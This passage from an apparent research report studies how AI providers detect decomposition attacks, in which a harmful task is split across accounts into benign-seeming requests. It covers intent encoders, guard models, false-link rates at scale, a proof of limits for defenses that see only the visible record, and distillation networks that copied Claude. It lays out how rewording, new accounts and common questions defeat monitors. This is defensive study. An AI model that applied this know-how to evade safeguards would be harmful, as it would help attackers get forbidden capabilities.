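where s⁺ is the cosine similarity of the positive pair and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The sum covers the similarities s⁻ between either fragment and each of the 510 fragments from other tasks, 1,020 in all.

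Suppose a batch contained only the robot's battery and torque questions, whose similarity is 0.36, and a battery question from a bicycle repair task, whose similarity to the robot's battery question is 0.78. With the bicycle question as the only negative and τ set to 0.1, the fraction is about 0.015 and the loss is 4.2. If training raised the first similarity to 0.8 and lowered the second to 0.3, the fraction would be 0.993 and the loss would be below 0.01. The encoder thus learns to give less weight to a shared topic and more to other features that fragments of the same task share.

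Training took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The encoder also takes little compute to run, because it has about a fifth of the parameters and half the vector length assumed in the earlier cost estimates.

### What one rewording costs

The test used 2,005 fragments from 334 tasks that the encoder had not seen in training. For each fragment, the researchers measured the share of the other fragments from its task that appeared among its ten nearest neighbors. They repeated the test after Qwen3-8B had reworded each fragment once.

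| Encoder | Parameters | Recall in the top ten, original wording | Recall in the top ten, after one rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentAlign-MiniLM | 22 million | 76.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 600 million | 71.9% | 58.8% |
| Harrier-OSS-v1 | 600 million | 70.5% | 56.5% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, untrained for intent | 22 million | 69.1% | 53.0% |

IntentAlign-MiniLM did best in both tests and declined the least when fragments were reworded, by 11.7 percentage points compared with 13.1 for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Still, after a single rewording, it found fewer companions than the encoder without special training found for the original fragments. The result may also somewhat overstate how well the trained encoder handles rewording, because Qwen3-8B wrote the rewordings for both training and testing. A person or a different model might change the text in ways that were absent from the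 training data.

Encoders also lose some accuracy on ordinary tasks when the text is reworded. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, had a language model paraphrase standard test sets before testing encoders on them. The average score of five encoders fell by 2.7 points across seven kinds of English task. These scores measure different things from recall in the top ten, so the losses can't be compared directly.

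Scores for sorting short banking questions by purpose fell by 5.8 points after paraphrasing, but scores for comparing news articles, which averaged 461 words, rose slightly. This difference is the more useful finding for a provider because most fragments are short. Frank and Afli suggest that each word counts for more in a short text, so replacing a few can move its vector a long way. A larger encoder probably wouldn't solve this. On tests of sentence similarity, the smallest Qwen3 encoder lost 4.2 points and the largest, with 8 billion parameters, lost 5.0.

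### Judging a request with its neighbors

The guard model receives the new request and its nearest neighbors, unlabeled and in order of similarity, along with three worked examples. It must name the likely task in one sentence before giving a verdict, and answer "benign" if the requests cover unrelated topics. The prompt also states that all the requests come from one larger task, which the search was supposed to establish.

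Liao and colleagues tested guards on the reworded fragments, 1,102 of which came from harmful tasks and 903 from benign ones. Recall here is the share of the 1,102 harmful-task fragments that the guard labeled harmful. For comparison, they also gave the guards random fragments from the same task as the probe.

| Guard model | Requests added | Precision / recall, nearest neighbors | Precision / recall, random fragments of the same task |
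|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 92.9% / 49.5% | 93.3% / 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 92.6% / 66.0% | 94.8% / 64.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 91.2% / 76.5% | 94.9% / 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 91.7% / 52.1% | 90.7% / 40.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 92.5% / 66.1% | 93.3% / 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 91.3% / 74.1% | 94.0% / 76.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 95.5% / 38.8% | 96.6% / 28.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 | 96.7% / 53.0% | 98.1% / 50.8% |
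| Qwen3-14B | 5 | 95.3% / 58.5% | 99.1% / 62.3% |

Using more neighbors raised recall for every guard, with little change in precision. The largest guard had the best precision but missed the most, because it was less likely to label anything harmful.

With one or three neighbors, the encoder's choices led to higher recall than random fragments of the right task. Liao and colleagues think the encoder picks the fragments that reveal most about the task, but they didn't test this separately. A simpler explanation is that close neighbors share a topic. A guard that sees the robot's battery question next to its calibration question may decide that the topics are unrelated and, as instructed, answer "benign." Two questions about batteries look more like parts of one project. This would also explain why encoders without training on split tasks had the same advantage. With Qwen3-8B as the guard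 and one neighbor, the other four encoders in the study reached recalls of 49.3% to 50.5%, compared with 40.7% for random fragments. With five neighbors the advantage disappeared, since the average task has only six fragments and five random ones usually cover nearly all of it.

The neighbors may not come from the right task. If the encoder retrieves a fragment of another harmful task on the same subject, the guard is more likely to label the request harmful, and the test counts that as correct. This happens easily in the test because 55% of its requests belong to harmful tasks. In a provider's traffic, the neighbor would nearly always be a harmless question from an unrelated user.

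The false positive rates are also far too high for automatic blocking. With five neighbors, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 81 of the 903 benign requests, or 9.0%, and Qwen3-14B flagged 3.5%. The TwinGate paper suggests a ceiling of 0.2%. In the earlier example of a million requests containing 100 fragments, the Llama guard would find about 77 of those fragments and flag about 90,000 other requests. The benign requests in this test were all fragments of split tasks, so the rate on everyday requests could differ, but it would have to be far lower to make automatic blocking practical. Liao and colleagues present the method as a tool for monitoring and triage.

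### Fifty thousand real requests

A bank of 2,005 fragments is tiny, so the researchers also searched for the test fragments among real requests. They drew 50,000 separate requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For each probe, the bank held these requests and the other fragments of the probe's own task. A search counted as correct if the single nearest neighbor came from that task, which is an easier test than finding most of the other fragments.

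| What the bank contained, besides the rest of the probe's task | Correct top hits, IntentAlign-MiniLM | Correct top hits, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 WildChat requests | 95.7% | 88.2% |
| The same, plus all fragments of 24 other tasks | 91.0% | 85.1% |
| The same 50,000, plus five look-alikes for each probe | 77.2% | 71.4% |
| The same 50,000, plus both additions | 77.2% | 70.9% |

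Results hardly changed when the 50,000 requests came from complete conversations instead.

The look-alikes were similar fragments that served other tasks. Five of them made the top hit wrong far more often than 50,000 ordinary WildChat requests did, because a stored request can displace the correct top hit only if it is closer to the probe than every fragment of the probe's own task. Almost all WildChat requests are about something else. Many probably also differ in style, since people wrote them and a language model probably wrote most of the fragments. An encoder could use that difference to find the right neighbors without recognizing the task.

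Liao and colleagues chose the look-alikes with IntentAlign-MiniLM, so the test is hardest for their own encoder. This may help explain why Harrier then found 84.4% of the task's other fragments among the top ten, compared with 76.3% for IntentAlign-MiniLM. But Harrier had found only 80.5% before the look-alikes were added. Adding competitors to a fixed bank can't move the correct fragments up the list, so Harrier's two runs must have differed in some other way.

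The encoders did much worse on harmful probes than on benign ones. With both additions in the bank, the five encoders put a fragment of the right task first for 51.3% to 62.2% of harmful probes and 88.0% to 95.7% of benign probes. IntentAlign-MiniLM must have been at or near the top of both ranges, given its overall score of 77.2%. Harmful probes may be harder because the harmful tasks in the collection cover fewer subjects and so resemble one another more. The overall score overstates how well the encoder retrieves fragments of harmful tasks, which is what a provider needs it for.

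For a large provider, 50,000 requests are only about 1.4 seconds of traffic, and a larger store contains more unrelated requests that resemble the probe. We can roughly estimate the effect from the WildChat result. Suppose each unrelated request has the same small chance, *p*, of being closer to the probe than any other fragment of the same task. The chance that none of *N* requests is closer is then (1 − p)^N, so a score of 95.7% with 50,000 requests implies that *p* is about 1 in 1.1 million. With a million requests the score would fall to about 42%, and in a day's 3 billion about 2,600 unrelated requests would be closer than the right one. But *p* varies a great deal between probes, so fragments about unusual subjects would remain easy to link, while common questions would become hard to link sooner. The test can't measure how many fragments are of each kind.

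### Recognizing reworded copies

Searching stored text had already worked well for a related problem, detecting whether a language model had written a text. Existing detectors often failed once someone had paraphrased the text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that a model's provider store everything the model writes and search it for a close match to any suspect text that someone submits.

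Krishna and colleagues tested this with 15 million stored passages and a model built to paraphrase whole paragraphs. They set the threshold so that the system wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts. It recognized 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of old books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. In a separate test at the same false positive rate, paraphrasing cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, which instead looks for statistical traces of machine writing, from 70.3% to 4.6%.

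The search became less reliable as the store grew. When it went from 1 million to 15 million passages, detection fell by one point for the book passages and by 9.6 points for the Wikipedia ones. If detection of the Wikipedia passages kept falling by the same amount with each doubling, the search would find about 62% of them in a store of 3 billion. Krishna and colleagues were more optimistic, partly because long passages are unlikely to match by accident. In their tests, the system recognized fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when the excerpts were 20 tokens long, and results leveled off only at around 50 tokens. The robot builder's questions have about ten words each, so they are shorter than even the 20-token excerpts.

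Later work found that repeated paraphrasing weakens the method. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) reports that it worked well after one round of paraphrasing, but its accuracy fell to about 50% after five. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites another study that found a 75% drop after five rounds. The survey adds that nobody knows whether the search failed to recognize the same meaning or the meaning had changed. This matters for split tasks because a fragment that has become a different question may no longer get the attacker a useful answer.

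Even a heavily reworded copy of a request is easier to find than another part of the same task. The copy keeps almost all of the original's content, so it should stand out in a search. Krishna and colleagues report that two human translations of the same paragraph scored 0.76 on average with their encoder, while two random paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09. That gap is wide enough for a threshold to separate the two cases easily. But two fragments of one task are more like two paragraphs from the same book, which a good paraphrase detector should keep apart. An intent encoder has to place those fragments close together while keeping them apart from unrelated users' requests on the same subject.

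Shared words also help identify paraphrases of long passages. In the 2023 tests, BM25, an older search method that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, beat the encoder. In one test on heavily paraphrased answers, BM25 recognized 95.2% and the encoder 75.4%. A paraphrase of a long passage usually keeps its names and technical terms. A short question has few such words to keep. Given one wording of the robot's battery question, the hashing system described earlier would find the other only 16% of the time.

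### Making links survive rewording

The most direct remedy is to train on paraphrases. Liao and colleagues measured recall in the top ten on reworded fragments. Training on the original fragments alone raised it from 53.0% to 61.5%, and adding data that included both paraphrases and 600 more harmful tasks raised it to 64.9%. The paraphrases themselves may therefore have contributed less than 3.4 points.

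A provider can also paraphrase what it stores. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (2024) describes a detector that rewords its reference texts and compares each suspect text with both versions. Storing one extra version of every request would double the size of the index. *SEFD* (2024) instead updates the store when it recognizes a paraphrase, replacing the old version with the new one so that the next rewording will be closer to the stored text. This helps only if the provider sees the intermediate versions. With ordinary requests, repeated false matches could also gradually replace an entry with an unrelated question.

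Comparing summaries should remove much of the effect of wording, as it does in Clio. If an 8-billion-parameter model read each 100-token request and wrote a summary of the same length, the arithmetic would cost about $16,000 a day at the earlier prices, though writing text uses processors less efficiently than reading it. But a summary can't supply a connection that the request doesn't contain, so a summary of the torque question still wouldn't mention a robot.

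Another option is to compare answers, and the method of Krishna and colleagues is the best evidence for it. Answers are usually longer than questions, so the search has more text to compare, and the provider's own model writes them. Two wordings of the battery question would probably get similar answers. However, Krishna and colleagues used the method to find copied text and didn't test it on fragments with different answers. The provider also can't compare answers until the model has written them, so the method is better suited to later review than to immediate blocking.

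Translation is a more extreme kind of rewording. If the robot builder asked about batteries in English and torque in Spanish, an encoder trained mainly on English might well miss the link. A multilingual encoder, which learns to give a sentence and its translation nearby vectors, should do better. In Frank and Afli's tests, paraphrasing lowered multilingual encoders' scores by an average of 1.2 points across 25 languages, less than on English tasks. But each paraphrase stayed in the language of the original, so the tests didn't measure how well these encoders connect fragments in different languages. Clio's test on conversations in 15 languages suggests that summaries in a single language could also help.

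## False links between unrelated users

If a provider lowers its similarity threshold, it can recover some of the links that rewording breaks, but it will also link more requests from unrelated people. Those people may be refused an answer or come under suspicion.

### A small error rate at a large provider

In the TwinGate paper, Sun and colleagues report that their system caught at least one fragment of more than 76% of split tasks while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. OpenAI counted 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, slightly below the 3 billion used in the cost estimates. At that volume and a 0.2% error rate, the system would wrongly block 5 million requests a day. If 1,000 split tasks ran each day, it would catch 760 of them and wrongly block about 6,600 requests for each task caught.

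The figure of 1,000 tasks is a guess. Liao and colleagues point out that measuring how common these attacks are would take private logs that outside researchers don't have. If there were 100,000 tasks a day, a provider would get 66 false flags per task caught. If there were 1,000, the provider would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 3.3 million, rather than 0.2% (1 in 500), to get only one false flag per task caught.

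If a system wrongly blocks 0.2% of requests, someone who sends 20 requests a day would run into a wrong block about once every 25 days. In practice, most of the errors would affect people whose work is close to a forbidden subject, and those people would be blocked far more often.

### How false matches grow with the store

This calculation uses the 0.2% rate, which is unlikely to hold at a provider's scale. TwinGate needs only one close neighbor to block a request, so each stored request adds another chance of an accidental match.

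The formula from the WildChat estimate applies again. If each stored request falsely matches a new one with the same small probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false match among *N* stored requests is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN).

The TwinGate results allow a rough estimate of *p*. The researchers had a dataset of roughly 3.62 million requests and set aside a tenth of it for testing. If the test stream contained that whole tenth, the store grew from empty to about 362,000 requests and held about 181,000 on average. A false positive rate of 0.2% then implies that *p* is about 1 in 90 million, rounded to 1 in 100 million in the table.

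| Stored requests | Time to collect them at 2.5 billion a day | False matches expected per new request | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181,000 | 6 seconds | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 35 seconds | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 6 million | 3.5 minutes | 0.06 | 5.8% |
| 100 million | 58 minutes | 1 | 63% |
| 2.5 billion | 1 day | 25 | almost 100% |

In the TwinGate tests, one 40 GB graphics processor could hold at most six million entries. The tests measured the system's speed at that size, but not its accuracy. By this formula, the system would wrongly block 95% of new requests after about three hours of traffic.

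The real increase would probably be slower because some requests are far more likely to match falsely than others, as the look-alikes in the test by Liao and colleagues showed. If only 1% of benign requests were close enough to a forbidden subject to match anything falsely, the false positive rate would level off at 1% however large the store became, which would still mean 25 million false flags a day.

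Repeated questions also violate the independence assumption. When a new request is nearly identical to an earlier one, TwinGate reuses the earlier verdict. It would therefore keep allowing a common question that it had allowed once, but it would also repeat a wrong block for everyone who worded the question nearly the same way.

The estimate of *p* may also be too high. Many of the benign test requests were parts of harmless tasks that the researchers had split up with three different models. Some of the false matches may therefore have joined parts of the same task, and adding more strangers' requests to the store wouldn't create more matches of that kind.

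A provider could set a stricter threshold, but it would lose true links too. To keep the rate at 0.2% with 2.5 billion stored requests, it would have to make false matches about 14,000 times rarer. No published test covers a threshold that strict, but a simple model gives a rough estimate of the loss. It assumes that the similarities of unrelated pairs follow a bell curve, and that the similarity of the strongest true link in each task follows another with the same spread. The threshold would then have to rise by about 1.5 standard deviations, and recall by task would fall from 76% to about 22%. The true figure could be quite different, because real similarities may not follow a bell curve so far from the average.

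Another option is to require more than one match. With the false positive rate held below 0.2%, the TwinGate paper reports a recall of 0.77 when the system needs one neighbor, 0.73 when it needs two and 0.51 when it needs three. The first block also comes later, at the fourth request on average instead of between the second and third. At a provider's scale this wouldn't help much, since a request with 25 false matches would meet any of these requirements.

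A smaller store would help more. TwinGate merges similar entries and discards those that haven't matched anything recently, and it lost little accuracy with a store a quarter the size of the traffic. But a quarter of a day's traffic is still 625 million requests, which by the formula gives about six false matches per request. The clustering monitor of Brown and colleagues reviews a cluster only if it contains several entries that already look suspicious. That leaves far fewer entries to match by accident, although suspicious requests probably resemble one another more than ordinary ones do.

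### Two worlds with the same records

Even if a provider solved all of this and understood exactly what every request asked for, it couldn't see who combined the answers. Bowen Sun, TwinGate's lead author, examined this problem with a partly different group in the August 2026 paper on unlinkable identities.

In their proof, Sun and colleagues compare two scenarios with identical texts, account names, order and timing. In one, the robot builder controls all three accounts and pools the answers. In the other, the accounts belong to three strangers.

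The provider's system receives the same first request in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. The history is then the same when the second request arrives, so it makes the same decision again, and so on. (If the system makes random choices, the proof uses the same random numbers in both worlds.) It therefore allows or blocks the same requests in both worlds, even though only the builder ends up with the plans for a robot.

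More analysis of the requests doesn't change this, because the embeddings, summaries and draft answers all come from the same requests and are therefore the same in both worlds. Blocking every request would stop the builder, but it wouldn't show whether there was one.

A provider can't be certain whether the requests came from one builder or several strangers, but one explanation may still be more likely than the other. If three new accounts asked the three questions within a minute from the same network, a single builder might be much more likely, and Sun and colleagues accept that such clues can reveal something. A provider can act on the likelier explanation, but it will sometimes be wrong, and the number of strangers it blocks depends on how often they produce the same pattern.

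### The cost of stopping a single attempt

Sun and colleagues calculate that number for the hardest case, in which the attacker's request looks no different from its matched controls (benign requests for the same capability).

Suppose robots were forbidden, and that besides the builder, 40 strangers asked about batteries, 25 about torque and 10 about calibration. The provider needs to block only one of the builder's three questions, and blocking calibration affects the fewest strangers. The 11 calibration questions look equally suspicious, so the provider has to block all of them, including the 10 from strangers, to be sure of stopping the builder. If it flips a coin to decide whether to block all 11 or none, it stops the builder half the time and blocks five strangers on average.

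With several forbidden tasks, one finds the cheapest part of each and adds up the numbers of matched controls. Call the total *D*, and let *B* be the number of matched controls that the provider blocks on average. If the attacker gets one attempt at each part, the success rate against the least protected task is at least

1 − B/D,

until *B* reaches *D*, when it can fall to zero. This applies to any system that uses only the visible record, however well it understands the requests. The proof assumes that no two tasks share a part. Sharing makes defense somewhat cheaper, because one block can then disrupt several tasks.

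The researchers applied the formula to 91 tasks with 365 parts in total. With one matched control for each part, *D* is 91, one for each task. Reducing attack success to zero therefore requires blocking 91 of the 365 controls, or 24.93%. If the provider may block only 1% of the controls, an average of 3.65, the attack success rate is still at least 96%.

They also had a larger set of 11,393 matched controls, with 10 to 53 for each part. For this set, *D* is 1,998, and stopping every attack would also stop 17.54% of the controls. If at most 1% of the controls can be stopped, attack success can't fall below about 94%. A provider willing to leave some tasks unprotected could do better by focusing on the tasks that can be stopped with the fewest controls affected. Stopping a quarter of the tasks this way would stop 2.23% of the controls.

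### Familiar accounts and new ones

False links do much less harm if the provider can recognize its benign users. Suppose one engineering school sends all the benign calibration questions from an account the provider has known for years. The provider can let that account continue and block the first calibration question from any account it doesn't know. The builder's question comes from a new account, so the provider blocks it.

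Sun and colleagues considered two extreme cases to calculate how many of their 11,393 controls would be wrongly stopped. When all the controls for a part came from one stable group of accounts, stopping every attack also stopped 91 controls (about 0.80%), which were the first requests for each task. When every benign user arrived through a new account, stopping every attack also stopped 17.54% of the controls.

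Across 800 random arrangements between these extremes, with the provider allowed to block 1% of the controls, the median attack success was 80%. Success was between 36% and 91% in 90% of the arrangements. In general, protection that worked against a single attempt largely disappeared when attackers could try again.

These results make it important for a provider to know how many of its legitimate users are new, which is much easier to measure than pooling. A rule that trusts familiar accounts shifts the false links onto newcomers. For example, a student who opens an account to ask one question about calibration would look exactly like the builder.

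### Defenses under a limit on false blocks

To compare actual systems with these limits, Sun and colleagues wrote cybersecurity programming tasks that language models refuse when asked directly. They ran the programs only in an isolated environment. They kept a task only if a model would answer each part separately and the combined answers passed automatic tests. For matched controls, they had models rewrite each part for harmless settings, and kept a rewrite only if its answer passed the original part's test.

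For each part, the attacker's request rotated among the equivalent requests, so a defense couldn't succeed just by recognizing the attacker's wording.

Each defense's thresholds were chosen on separate tasks to block at most 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of ordinary requests. The second limit is generous, since it would allow 12.5 million blocked requests a day out of 2.5 billion. The table shows the results for 21 tasks, with WildChat requests as the ordinary traffic. An attack succeeds if the attacker gets every necessary answer on the first attempt.

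| Defense | Successful attacks | Matched controls blocked | Ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge reading neutral records of what each request provides | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety classifier reading single requests | 100% | 0% | 0.498% |
| Judge reading a summary of related requests | 97.64% | 0.641% | 0.135% |
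| Classifier using words and characters | 94.61% | 1.320% | 0% |
| Judge comparing requests with known forbidden tasks | 94.44% | 1.377% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known parts of forbidden tasks | 93.88% | 1.419% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of what every request provides | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |

TwinGate and the clustering monitor stopped no attacks, because the only settings that met both limits blocked no requests. The judge that read a summary of related requests was the only defense that stopped any attacks within the limits, and it stopped about 2%. Three other defenses stopped 5% to 6%, but they blocked too many matched controls.

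Five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for these capabilities from ordinary traffic with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, but they couldn't distinguish the attacker's requests from the matched controls. On a second set of tasks, the researchers tried 1,381 threshold settings and, for each, divided the share of attack requests blocked by the share of controls blocked. The median ratio was 1.03, where 1 means that the defense blocked both equally often.

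The last row of the table shows why perfect understanding isn't enough. This defense keeps one record of every capability the model has provided to anyone, and blocks any request that would complete a forbidden task. If one stranger has received the battery answer and another the torque answer, it blocks a third stranger's calibration question. In its test, it stopped every attack but also blocked 22.34% of the 2,167 matched controls. Even with the blocks chosen in hindsight, it would have blocked 17.12% of the controls.

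Sun and colleagues also tried keeping a separate record for each account or group of accounts that the provider could connect. This blocked no matched controls, but it also failed to stop any attack that used a new account for each request. For comparison, they told another system who would combine the answers, which a provider can't see. That system stopped every attack and blocked no benign requests.

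Thresholds also transferred poorly to new subjects. On 11 task families that no defense had trained on, the judge that read summaries cut attack success to 2.54% but blocked 64.73% of the matched controls. When the researchers instead chose thresholds on those tasks and limited blocked controls to 1%, the lowest attack success rate was 96.29%.

### How far to trust the comparison

TwinGate's score here seems inconsistent with the 76% recall in its paper. The choice of benign requests probably explains most of the difference. The TwinGate paper took them from general collections of instructions, so few are likely to have the same answer as an attack fragment. The system could do well in that test by recognizing forbidden subjects, which doesn't help when a benign user needs the same answer as the attacker.

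The adaptation also put TwinGate at a disadvantage. Its encoders read only the first 64 tokens of each request, while the median attack request had 1,303. Nearly all the matched controls shared boilerplate that took up more than half of those 64 tokens. After Sun and colleagues fixed this, the intent encoder could partly separate the relevant requests from ordinary traffic, with an AUC of 0.78.

The repaired version still blocked nothing when held to the limits. Almost every relevant request, whether from the attacker or a benign user, had a stored neighbor with a similarity of at least 0.999, so no usable threshold could separate the attacker's requests from benign ones. Settings that met only the limit on matched controls blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary requests. These results support the concern about large stores, although the matched controls resembled one another more than real requests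 would.

The clustering monitor's result is even less informative. The adapted version used a small judge that received at most the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched controls opened with more background than that, so the actual question was cut off. The original might do considerably better, because Brown and colleagues used a stronger judge and designed their monitor for long agent transcripts. The 1 − B/D limit would still apply whenever the attacker's requests looked the same as the controls.

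No one knows how often that happens in real traffic. The researchers built it into their test by rotating the attacker's role, and there is no public data on who combines answers outside a provider's service. Real attackers might reveal themselves through their timing or wording. The tasks were also synthetic and covered only cybersecurity programming, so results could differ for other subjects.

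Attack success also depends heavily on the number of matched controls. On the 11 new families, with one control per attack request, two of the judges cut attack success to about 40% and 65%. With 11.6 controls per attack request, attack success was at least 99.4% for every defense that met the limits. A provider may therefore have a reasonable chance of linking requests for something that few other people need, but it has much less chance with common technical questions.

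The choice of denominator can also make the same defense's rate of wrongly blocked requests look low or high. In one simulation, requests for the relevant capabilities made up 0.061% of benign traffic. At that share, the defense with exact knowledge would block only 0.0155% of all benign requests, well below the 0.2% ceiling that the TwinGate paper suggests. A provider with 2.5 billion requests a day would still wrongly block about 390,000 of them daily, and every first attempt would fail.

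Sun and colleagues object that adding unrelated traffic to the denominator only makes a defense look less disruptive than it is. The overall rate still helps a provider decide how many complaints it can handle. But a security engineer who needs these capabilities every day would lose about a quarter of the requests that involve them, even if the overall rate is low. In any case, no provider knows exactly what every request provides or has a complete list of forbidden tasks.

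### Review instead of blocking

A common argument is that a provider can tolerate many more false links if it reviews linked requests instead of blocking them. Liao and colleagues warn that automatic blocking could hurt benign users when the system combines unrelated past requests into something that looks harmful.

Blocking a request does limited harm each time. A student whose calibration question is refused can look up the answer elsewhere, and nobody at the company reads the student's other requests. But people who work near forbidden subjects will run into such refusals repeatedly.

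If a flag leads to a review, the student gets the answer and usually never learns about the link. However, if each of the 5 million daily flags took one minute to check, the provider would need more than 10,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. A language model would have to check the flags first, which would cost about $20,000 a day at the 0.4 cents a call assumed earlier.

Suppose the model dismissed 99% of the false flags. About 50,000 a day would remain. At a minute each, they would keep around 100 reviewers busy, though reading a whole cluster carefully would take longer. If the reviewers wrongly closed the account in 1% of these cases, 500 people a day would lose their accounts. Review would make most false links nearly harmless, but losing an account is much worse than having one answer blocked, especially for someone who relies on the service for work.

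Review also affects people the system never flagged. If each case file contained requests from ten accounts, reviewers could see requests from up to half a million accounts a day, nearly all belonging to people who had done nothing wrong.

A reviewer reading the file also can't tell from the requests whether three questions came from one builder or three strangers, but a reviewer has time to look for other evidence. Sun and colleagues say that information about payment, reputation and reliable links between identities could get around their limit. A provider should want some evidence of this kind before it closes an account, since similar questions alone can't show that the account's owner did anything wrong.

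Meanwhile, a builder who needs only three answers will probably have all of them before anyone opens the file.

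## Account networks that copied Claude's outputs

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed several networks of accounts that it had linked partly through evidence other than the text of requests, such as IP addresses and payment methods. It says Chinese AI companies used the networks for distillation, or training one model on another model's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and hadn't authorized this use.

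In distillation, unlike in a decomposition attack, each answer is useful on its own as training data. But a developer needs a very large number of answers, so the accounts are much easier to find than the robot builder's three accounts.

### How much each account sent

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) through about 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, or about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Dividing the total by 3,500 gives about 43,000 exchanges per account.

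The second average is almost certainly too high, because it counts only the 3,500 accounts active at the peak. Alibaba's operators had two main pools of accounts, and Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 before the traffic moved to the other. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic had earlier told two US senators, in June, that the operators had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges. If about 25,000 accounts produced all 151 million exchanges, the average would be about 6,000 per account.

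The table also includes Zhipu (which operates abroad as Z.ai), the phone maker Xiaomi, and a case in which Moonshot allegedly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude. The Zhipu row is based on the assumption that the 273 accounts Anthropic counted sent all of the exchanges listed.

| Campaign, by Anthropic's count | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
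| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | 16 million | 24,000 | not given | 670 | unknown |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, May to July, divided by accounts at the peak | 151 million | 3,500 | 92 | 43,000 | 470 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 | 860 |
| Zhipu, processing of Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 2,800 | 280 |
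| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 56 | 6 |

An account with 860 exchanges a day averages one request every 100 seconds around the clock, while an account with six a day looks like one person with a few questions.

### What volume and repetition add

When each account in a campaign sends hundreds of requests, a provider can find the accounts with a detector that misses nearly all of those requests. Suppose a detector flags 1% of a campaign's requests and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and the provider investigates any account with at least three flags. An account that sends 670 campaign requests gets 6.7 flags on average and has about a 96% chance of getting at least three. An account that sends 670 ordinary requests has about a 1 in 20,000 chance. The robot builder's accounts cannot reach three flags because each sends only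 one request.

This calculation assumes that flags are independent, but a company whose software sends the same template all day could collect many false flags at once.

Repetition also gives each request many close neighbors. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anyone might send that prompt, but Anthropic describes variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Alibaba's operators allegedly inserted one fixed prompt into every request. A plain text search could find that prompt, and embeddings would help if the operators varied the wording. Clio found spam networks through similar repetition.

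Popular software, such as a coding tool, may also send the same instructions from every account that uses it. A provider would therefore have to recognize common templates and look for unfamiliar ones that suddenly appear in many new accounts.

Even late detection is useful against distillation. Anthropic says it discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic then released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A ban at that point could still have kept many answers from MiniMax.

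### Finding a network and naming its operator

A provider can detect that accounts work together without knowing who runs them. Attribution, the step of naming the operator, needs further evidence.

Anthropic describes classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" that look for patterns typical of distillation, including requests designed to draw out Claude's reasoning. It also has tools for finding coordinated activity across many accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic thinks the operators spread requests over the accounts to get more answers and avoid detection.

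Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using correlated IP addresses, request metadata (information sent with a request, apart from its text), and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic fit the company's published product plans.

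Such evidence can link accounts whose requests have nothing in common. A shared payment card is also stronger evidence of a link than a shared question, because strangers rarely pay with the same card. But each kind of evidence can have an innocent explanation or point to the wrong party. Many people at a university may share an IP address, and a shared payment method may belong to a reseller with hundreds of customers. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking an account to a pool didn't establish who had written each request.

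US security agencies recommend watching for similar signs. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists continuous use without idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, unusual ratios of subscription to API use, coordinated account pools, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. Most of these signs require a history of activity, so they can't be checked for an account that has sent only one question.

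Anthropic doesn't report the recall or false positive rate of its detection, or how many accounts it wrongly linked or banned. It also doesn't say whether embeddings or clustering helped find these networks. Its disclosures show that a provider can find some large networks, but not how well the text-based systems described earlier would have worked.

### How far others confirm the claims

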